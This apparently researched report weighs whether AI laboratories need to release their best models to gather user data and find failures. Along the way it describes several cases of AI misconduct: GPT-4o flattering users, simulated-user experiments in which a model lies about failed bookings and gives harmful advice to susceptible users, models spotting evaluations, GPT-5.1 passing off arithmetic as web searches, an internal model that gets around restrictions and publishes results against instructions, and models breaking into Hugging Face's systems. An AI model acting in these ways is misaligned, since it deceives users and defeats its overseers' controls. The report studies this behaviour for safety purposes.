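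One result from this study weakens the argument for releasing the best model. The researchers used the heart predictor to score ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in A/B tests. If a predictor trained on one model's traffic can score another model's answers, a laboratory could collect reactions to an older public model and use them to train a newer private one. However, the finding covers only versions of the same chatbot and a reaction that mostly depends on tone. It may not extend to a much stronger model, which will be used for tasks that users never gave the old one.

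The longest record of gains from live use also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 generations of social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which started from Llama 3.1 and learned partly from real traffic. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight newly deployed models raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Instruction following rose from 59.2 to 84.8 percent. The team changed its data, reward models and training methods along the way, so the contribution of user reactions is unknown. Engagement is a goal for social chatbots but may not suit other uses, since someone who asks for a tax calculation may prefer a short conversation.

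### Learning from complaints

Many users write a reply explaining what was wrong, though few press a feedback button, and a written reply carries more information than a heart. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another study from Meta, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 percent of the messages, users tried again and gave some feedback, such as a clarification or a request for more detail. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

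The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When a user had asked for a change, the model rewrote its earlier answer to make that change, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For each request without a follow-up, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst using a summary of what that user had liked before.

OpenAI's o3 model then compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's originals. The untrained model won 32.5 percent of the comparisons, and the version trained on rewrites won 52 percent. A control version, trained on rewrites made without seeing the users' complaints, won 46.3 percent. So training without the complaints accounted for about 14 of the 19.5 points gained, and the complaints added fewer than six.

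Training with summaries of what users liked made almost no difference on general benchmarks. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, was 77.9 percent with the summaries and 77.0 percent with a generic reward. On the harder Arena-Hard, the generic reward was ahead by 0.1 point. As one would expect, the summaries helped more in fitting answers to the individual user, where the win rate was 61.0 percent against 52.7. Every version had trained on real users' requests, so the study can't show how much the requests themselves helped, though they may have helped more than the users' reactions did.

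The same paper reports that average scores on four reasoning benchmarks in mathematics and science rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent with feedback from simulated users. Human annotators had already marked the mistakes in 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, and the simulated user told the model which step looked wrong. Accurate criticism helps, even when it doesn't include the right answer. But people who ask a frontier model for a proof often do so because they couldn't write it, and they may not be able to find the bad step either.

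Jin and colleagues found that most of the benefit depended on filtering. Without a reward model to remove bad prompts and unhelpful feedback, training on rewrites raised the model's score by 2.5 points on the comparison with ChatGPT and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. With the filter, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. A laboratory therefore needs a fairly good way to judge answers before it can learn much from its users. Training on data from 1,268 people also improved the model more than training on the same amount from ten. That is a reason not to rely on a handful of partners, although a restricted release could easily reach 1,268 people.

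*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Most negative feedback did follow an unsatisfying answer, so it was informative about users, but it was disappointing as training data. When a strong model used the complaint to rewrite a weak model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than an answer the strong model wrote from scratch. Training on the feedback raised scores on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. The title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) states the opposing view. The value of feedback may depend on the task, since a strong model can detect a calculation error without feedback but can't detect that the user wanted the answer for a child.

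Some of the noise comes from turning words into scores. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary conversations, using a language model to grade each follow-up message for signs of satisfaction. A user who writes "Okay, next question" may be satisfied or may have given up. In such cases, the grading instructions allow the language model to raise or lower the grade based on its own assessment of the answer. The score then partly reflects that assessment, which a laboratory could have obtained without any users.

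These studies suggest that user feedback helps modestly, by making models better at what users react to, especially tone, personal fit and edits that people keep. There is little public evidence that it makes a frontier model better at hard reasoning. However, the controlled experiments used small models, and laboratories do not publish what they learn from their best data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

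Training on user feedback can make a model worse even as measures of user approval improve, as happened with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

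In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) put more of the blame on the feedback. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI had A/B tested several candidates on a small share of users, who preferred the one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline tests of ability and behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

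Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had liked it. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, a commentary on the launch, had guessed from the thin release notes that measures such as user retention had improved while general capabilities had changed little.

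OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version was also too flattering, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged when he criticised the last couple of updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

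A larger A/B test would not have prevented this, because people did like HH and a larger test would only have shown that more precisely. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but HH had also done well on daily return visits, so measuring over a longer period does not guarantee a better measure.

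The other changes rely less on users' approval. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to take its expert testers more seriously and to let volunteers try some models before release. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less likely to validate whatever users said. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent before the end of the year.

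### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

So many people saw GPT-4o's flattery that OpenAI heard about it within hours. Experiments from the previous year suggest that feedback can also teach a model to misbehave toward only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for approving of a harmful habit.

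The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while it gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. This would be expected from the update rule, because a model that can tell two groups apart earns the most reward by giving each group what it rewards. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and 2 percent of them would be 10 million people.

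Standard remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, up to three quarters of the total, had little effect on the harmful advice. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking people out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

All of the users and ratings were simulated, and some of the scenarios are unrealistic by the paper's own account. The models were also small, although the same behaviour appeared in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in real products. But they do show why a laboratory might miss it, since a model trained with only 2 percent of users susceptible scored the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

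## Which failures come to light only through public use?

ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within hours, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. OpenAI has long argued that a developer cannot foresee every way a model will fail, and so has to learn from use. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases a model in steps, watches what happens, and corrects the faults before going further. A laboratory that doesn't release its best model will not learn about any faults that appear only in public use.

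### How OpenAI's doctrine changed

According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. It worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), an early full account of the approach, drew on nearly two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3. OpenAI would analyse a model's risks, give it to a small group of users, study pilots of new uses, monitor and limit traffic, and review incidents. It started with few users so that it could apply what it learned before a larger launch. When GPT-4 was new, OpenAI said release also benefited society, because people who had used the tools could take a fuller part in the debate about them.

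By early 2025 OpenAI was making a more ambitious version of this argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company had once expected a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, however, OpenAI said it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

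Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of the 2022 account, objected that OpenAI had already released GPT-2 iteratively, and that its caution had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. Fortune (2025) reports his concern that the new wording made OpenAI more likely to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The dispute is about the burden of proof. A laboratory can justify a release by what it expects to learn only if the likely harm is tolerable, and it has to judge that before the release.

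Altman promised to learn quickly and correct course in "Our Principles" (2026), and TechRadar put the promise in its headline. OpenAI gave a more detailed statement that July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, concluding that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. But OpenAI learned this from limited use inside the company. This version of the argument requires somebody to use the model under observation, but not necessarily the public.

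### A failure report is not a reward

Thumbs-up ratings and kept edits enter training as numbers, whereas a failure report describes what went wrong. The developer can respond by writing a new test, adding training examples, blocking a kind of request or changing a policy. One clear report can be enough to act on, but it takes thousands of reactions to distinguish a reward signal from noise.

A response can please the user and still be harmful. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a user who wanted help rewriting a message that asked another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The model had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished version anyway. An automated check flagged the conversation only because the user seemed to be in distress, which OpenAI calls a fortunate catch. A user who gets the message they wanted may well press thumbs-up,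 and training on that feedback would reward the model for helping with a possible scam.

### How many failures can a clean test hide?

Suppose that a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and a tester tries *n* independent ones. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5 percent, a clean result would be surprising, so the tester can rule out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence. The limit is the rate at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

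*p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n*

After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, up to 3,000 of them could go wrong.

| Clean test conversations | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
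| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, a tester would need 300 million conversations without a failure, as many as the public has in three days. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a test of one million, but the public would encounter it about ten times a day.

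The formula also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Testing ten thousand rewordings of one question reveals much less than testing ten thousand different questions. If testers don't recognise a failure, they count that conversation as free of failures.

Developers can learn more from a small test by asking each question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request on the first attempt might comply once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this probability for each question and looked at how the highest value grows as the set of questions gets larger. Writing *P(n)* for the highest probability to expect among *n* questions, their method assumes that

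*−ln(−ln P(n)) ≈ A + B · ln n*

They fitted *A* and *B* to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extended the line to a much larger *n*. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the single riskiest question were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a laboratory still gets some warning of a danger that has not yet appeared.

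*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 309 harmful requests, each worded in 25 ways. Using 30 percent of the resulting questions, the researchers could reliably estimate the probability that the worst of the other 70 percent would exceed a given level of risk. However, they split the questions at random, so versions of almost every request would have ended up in both groups. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution. Their method can therefore predict that a known kind of attack will succeed if enough people try it, but not a kind of use that nobody thought to test.

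### How users differ from testers

OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation when it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Testing more thoroughly for disinformation would probably not have revealed the medical spam. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers, since earlier influence operations had involved people writing long texts. A pilot then showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

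Users also adapt to the model. Attackers try again after a refusal, and ordinary people attempt harder tasks once they find that a model can do them. Unlike one-line test questions, their requests come with long histories, missing files and personal circumstances. Developers have made some tests more realistic. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI ran mental-health evaluations over whole conversations and checked whether any of the model's replies broke its policies. But someone at the developer still has to imagine the user in these conversations.

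The model may behave differently too, because it can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests correctly, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but mistook only 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 percent of samples from one group of tests designed to catch misbehaviour and 26.8 percent from another, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. If a model behaves well because it expects to be tested, more tests of the same kind will only measure that good behaviour more precisely.

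### Calculator hacking and the replay of old conversations

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, habitually used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a behavior the company now calls calculator hacking. Users could believe that the model had looked something up when it had only done arithmetic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI know of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic between August 2025 and March 2026.

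Release exposed this failure, but OpenAI could have found it earlier. Williams and colleagues show that a method they call deployment simulation would have revealed it before the launch. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the older model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
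3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed grading procedure, and use the rates as a forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, all from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business and API customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are least informative about the professional work that companies' contracts protect.

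In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used simulated deployment to forecast how often its models would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across the releases studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. For the kinds of content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

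For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast gave the better estimate in 9 of the 20 categories, but the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need a warning about those categories, but they do not know beforehand which ones they will be.

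The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 100 million replies a day, that would be 35,200 daily cases instead of 1,700. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation used different software from the software that serves users. If the two had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

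This weakens the claim that a laboratory must release its best model to find its faults. Most of the error came from the simulated environment, which the laboratory can improve in private, and conversations with the older model were a fairly good substitute for conversations with the new one. Even old data from outside the company was of some use when the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly indicated which of two models was better behaved 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

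But the GPT-5 models were closely related. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show what would happen after a sudden jump in a model's abilities, because people would then start using it in ways that do not appear in old conversations. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would still occur almost 500 times a day.

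Sessions in which a model uses tools are harder to replay. The result of a search or file edit may depend on the state of a live system, and letting an unreleased model act on that system could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. It gave this model access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only connections. A judge model then could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated one as real in 49.5 percent of pairs, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulating model lacked those aids.

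The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers encountered them. But Nubank replaces any tool that changes something, such as an account, with an imitation, so the simulations don't test delays, stored data or side effects in the bank's real systems. The bank still relies on results with live customers when it decides what to deploy.

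### Failures that appeared without the public

Two cases that became public in July 2026 show that serious failures can surface before any release. The first involved an OpenAI model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During an internal evaluation, it published its results on a public website although OpenAI had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the results and built on them.

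OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour because they covered shorter tasks. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, and a long series of acceptable-looking actions could lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it.

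To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These are the company's own judgements, and it gave no failure rates. Still, OpenAI went through the full process of iterative deployment without involving any customers.

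In the second case, OpenAI was testing its models' safety when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes the breach as autonomous. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, responded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable misaligned model can already do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI did not need a release to discover this failure, which affected Hugging Face even though the models had not been released.

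Some failures that users find after a release might have been found earlier if evaluators had had more time and access. Outside evaluators told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to study a model, and that they often share one connection with a usage cap.

### What a varied public adds

Internal use best reveals the failures of agents that do long technical tasks. Employees give such agents code, computing power and access to company systems, so a model may have more opportunity to do damage inside the laboratory than in a customer's chat window. Staff can also describe a problem in detail, and the company can inspect the whole session without asking a customer's permission. These agents' failures are probably the most important ones for a laboratory that wants to automate its own research.

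Employee use is less likely to reveal rare failures. Suppose 5,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with a model. After 30 days they have had three million, and even if none of them went wrong, the failure rate could still be one in a million. At that rate, 100 million public conversations a day would produce 100 failures a day. The rate could be even higher, because employees of an AI company resemble each other more than the public does and often ask about similar work.

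Some failures depend on who the user is. In the experiment with a simulated therapist, the model gave harmful advice only to the 2 percent of users who rewarded it. A laboratory's staff may include few such people, and those few may not want to discuss an addiction on a system their employer monitors. The same difficulty applies to children, people in a mental-health crisis, speakers of languages nobody on the staff knows, and fraudsters. A laboratory can hire testers to play these parts, but they will act out the problems the laboratory has already thought of.

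Much of this variety is available from an older public model, since its users have the same languages, troubles and bad intentions. Releasing a frontier model also reveals the uses people invent because it can do something new, and the failures that follow. GPT-3's medical spam was one such failure. These failures are the strongest reason to release the frontier model, but they are also the hardest to count in advance, and OpenAI has published few examples of them.

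### Who bears the cost

Users usually discover a fault by being harmed by it. Suppose a failure affects one conversation in 100,000, and the developer needs 20 cases to see a pattern. With 100 million conversations a day, a full release produces those 20 cases in about half an hour. Another 980 follow by the end of the day, harming people without teaching the developer much. If the company instead gives the model to a random 1 percent of users, it needs two days to collect the 20 cases and can stop there. In practice most cases go unreported, so both kinds of release take longer to reveal the pattern and harm more people, but the limited release still takes 100 times as long.

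A small random group also has the advantage of being as varied as the public, unlike hand-picked partners such as the organizations that received Claude Mythos Preview. It does not help with very rare failures, which take 100 times as long to appear in 1 percent of the traffic. Some failures are also unacceptable even in a small group. A user who thinks the model searched the web when it only did a sum loses little, and the developer can correct the fault later. But even one case of a model giving someone workable instructions for a biological weapon may be too many, so the developer cannot treat the release as an experiment.

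The laboratory keeps most of the benefit of each discovery, since it can build a better next model, while users and bystanders bear much of the harm. This gives it a reason to release earlier than the public would want. It also needs only to find out what happened to benefit, not to tell anyone. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. By late November, OpenAI's *Research and releases* listed a framework for reporting such behaviour and six initial reports.

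## Can a laboratory get equivalent data without releasing its best model?

User data is a reason to release a frontier model only if the laboratory cannot get similar data more cheaply elsewhere. A laboratory could buy a company that already records people at work, hire experts, record its own staff or have models generate the data. It could also release a weaker model and learn from its users.

### What SpaceX bought with Cursor

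SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, which makes the Grok models and now calls itself SpaceXAI, in February 2026. Grok had long been weaker than its rivals at programming, as Semafor notes, and Cursor had detailed records of how professional programmers work with AI. *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) described the first agreement, in April, as a $10 billion collaboration that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion. In June SpaceX decided to buy Cursor with its own stock. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

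SpaceX gave data as one reason for the deal in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its public share sale. It wrote that Cursor's position in programmers' daily work produces "valuable developer interaction data", such as prompts, rounds of revision and decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX, the buyer, also described the data as verifiable and expected it to improve the training of its models, including Grok, though this expectation is not a measured result.

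The $60 billion cannot be the price of the data alone, because SpaceX also got a fast-growing business. Cursor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion by the end of April, and more than 3,000 customers each paid at least $100,000 a year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. SpaceX also needed Cursor's staff, because xAI had lost dozens of engineers and people who worked on training data. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) mentions Cursor's reach among expert software engineers as another likely attraction, because it gives Grok new customers.

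Before the deal, Cursor was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $50 billion. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) treats the other $10 billion as a risk premium tied to the success of the joint model. Investors at the $50 billion valuation would also have been counting on Cursor's data to improve Cursor's own models, so the $10 billion does not isolate the data's value to a laboratory. If SpaceX had walked away, it would have owed Cursor $1.5 billion for ending the option and $8.5 billion for services. Those services included joint work on models as well as any access to data, so that payment does not isolate the data's value either.

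The large companies that pay Cursor the most may also contribute little training data, since Privacy Mode is on by default for teams.

### Did the Cursor data improve Grok?

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) discloses in a footnote that the model "received supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its performance as an agent. Supplemental training is an extra stage between pretraining and the final rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

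Grok 4.6 did score higher than Grok 4.5 on the coding tests that outside companies and Cursor ran at the same "high" effort setting:

| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Tasks modelled on Cursor sessions | 66.7% | 69.9% | 3.2 |
| APEX-SWE | Integrating software and diagnosing faults | 53.6% | 56.4% | 2.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code that a project's maintainers would accept | 56.6% | 61.3% | 4.7 |
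| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long software projects | 54.0% | 65.9% | 11.9 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Projects lasting several hours | 29.4% | 31.9% | 2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line work | 15.7% | 26.0% | 10.3 |

The gain was smaller on CursorBench, the test closest to the new data, than on DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench. This is weak evidence against the Cursor data, because points on different tests are not equivalent and Grok 4.5 already did well on CursorBench.

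The larger problem is that SpaceXAI made many other changes at the same time. It ran supplemental training for longer than it had for Grok 4.5, with a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and more model-generated data. It also used Grok 4.5 to write the worked examples that Grok 4.6 was trained to imitate, and used other models to filter out the bad ones. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits the longer training run, the model-generated data and the improved training recipe for the model's stronger foundation, without mentioning users' records.

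Grok 4.5 is a poor baseline because SpaceXAI had trained that model alongside Cursor too, as Axios' *Scoop* reported in July. Comparing Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6 doesn't help either. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent on a newer CursorBench, compared with 40.4 percent for Grok 4.6, but Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says the newer model has a larger base model and had a longer RL run with harder problems.

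To isolate the effect of the Cursor data, SpaceXAI would have to train two copies of one model with the same recipe and computing power, giving one copy that data and the other an equal amount of ordinary code. Repeating this with a tenth of the data and with half of it would show whether the gains were levelling off. None of the published comparisons between Grok versions does this. Semafor may be right in predicting that Cursor's "vast swaths of data" would make SpaceX a formidable competitor, but the benchmark scores can't confirm it.

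The deal does show that a laboratory can get records of demanding work without attracting the users itself. Cursor had relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so many of its programmers were probably working with models stronger than Grok. SpaceX was buying data it could not collect through Grok, which had been too weak to attract those users. A laboratory that already has the strongest model could not do the same, because no other company's users would be working with a better one.

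### Hired experts

Paying people to write tasks and judge answers is the oldest substitute, and it is now a large business. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour, or about 17,600 hours of work a day. If judging one difficult answer takes half an hour, they could produce about 35,000 judgements a day at about $42.50 each.

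The earlier worked example used invented percentages. In it, a public product with a billion daily exchanges produced between 18,900 and 378,000 usable reactions a day. A workforce like Mercor's could match 18,900 a day but not 378,000, which at $42.50 per judgement would cost about $16 million a day, or $5.9 billion a year. Mercor's contractors also work for several laboratories, which pay Mercor a fee on top of the wages.

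Experts are most useful where user data is hardest to get. A bank will not let a laboratory train on its confidential files, but the laboratory can hire a former banker to build a similar case from invented documents. OpenAI did something similar for *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work they had produced in their jobs. OpenAI made GDPval to measure models, but a laboratory could commission training tasks in the same way.

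A hired expert knows what the task is supposed to test and usually supplies everything needed. Real clients forget to attach a file, change their minds, or ask for a spreadsheet when they need a decision. Experts can also disagree about quality. In GDPval, human graders comparing two pieces of work agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

### Purchased environments

An RL environment is a simulated workplace for a model. It might contain a copy of an online shop, tasks such as refunding an order, and a program that checks whether the model completed each task correctly. Specialist companies now build these environments for laboratories. Epoch AI's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), based on interviews with people in the business, puts the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed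 spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks.

A model can attempt a purchased task as many times as the laboratory likes, whereas each of the millions of exchanges a chatbot handles every hour provides only one attempt. If a thousand-dollar task yields thousands of graded attempts, each costs less than a dollar, not counting the computing power needed to run it.

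The main weakness is the checking program. If it only looks for a refund of $40 in the shop's database, the model may learn to refund $40 to the wrong customer. Ross Taylor, who formerly led AI research at Meta, told TechCrunch in 2025 that even the best publicly available environments usually need serious modification before they work. A model also learns nothing more from a task once it always succeeds at it. If a vendor sells the same environment to several laboratories, they all make the same improvement and none gains an advantage over the others.

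Environments reproduce kinds of work that the laboratory or the vendor already knows about. If neither knows that accountants have started using models to reconcile crypto accounts, nobody will commission an environment for it. A fairly small amount of public traffic can reveal this use, and the laboratory can then buy thousands of similar tasks.

### Recording employees and using models in-house

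In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. According to Nusca's newsletter, which relays a Reuters report on an internal memo, Meta wanted the recordings to train models on ordinary computer tasks that the models did poorly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The software runs only in a list of work apps and websites. Meta told employees in the memo that they could help just by doing their daily work.

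Meta already pays these people, so each additional hour of recording costs little more than storage and processing. If, for illustration, 10,000 employees each spent six hours a day in the listed apps, they would produce 60,000 hours of recordings a day, more than three times as many hours as Mercor's contractors were working in October 2025.

However, the recordings show how a person does a task, while user feedback concerns what a model did. A model can learn from a recording where people click to export a spreadsheet, but not whether its own way of exporting it would have annoyed them. Recordings also leave out the reasons for an action, so it may be unclear whether an employee who clicks through five menus is looking for something or is lost. Meta's staff work with Meta's software and procedures, so the recordings cover little of what happens in a hospital or a small law firm. Employees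 may also avoid some tasks, or do them elsewhere, when they know the company is recording.

A laboratory gets feedback on its newest model when its own staff use it. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic analysed 200,000 Claude Code sessions by its own employees and surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. A laboratory can also give staff several candidate models in one week without announcing any of them.

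Internal use by staff is probably the best source of data for a laboratory that mainly wants a model to do AI research. Its researchers do that work every day, and few people outside the field do. If the model proposes a change to a training method, the laboratory can run the experiment and measure the result, which is better evidence than a user's rating. For other kinds of work, the staff of an AI company are too similar to one another to represent the public.

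Agents can take the place of staff and produce far more sessions. One agent can give another a programming task, examine the result and ask for changes. The only direct cost is computing power, and no privacy policy restricts the use of the sessions. But when both agents are copies of the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the model misreads a date format, the agent that checks the work will probably misread it too. Such sessions are useful when something other than a model, such as a test suite or a measurement, determines whether the work succeeded.

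### Simulated users

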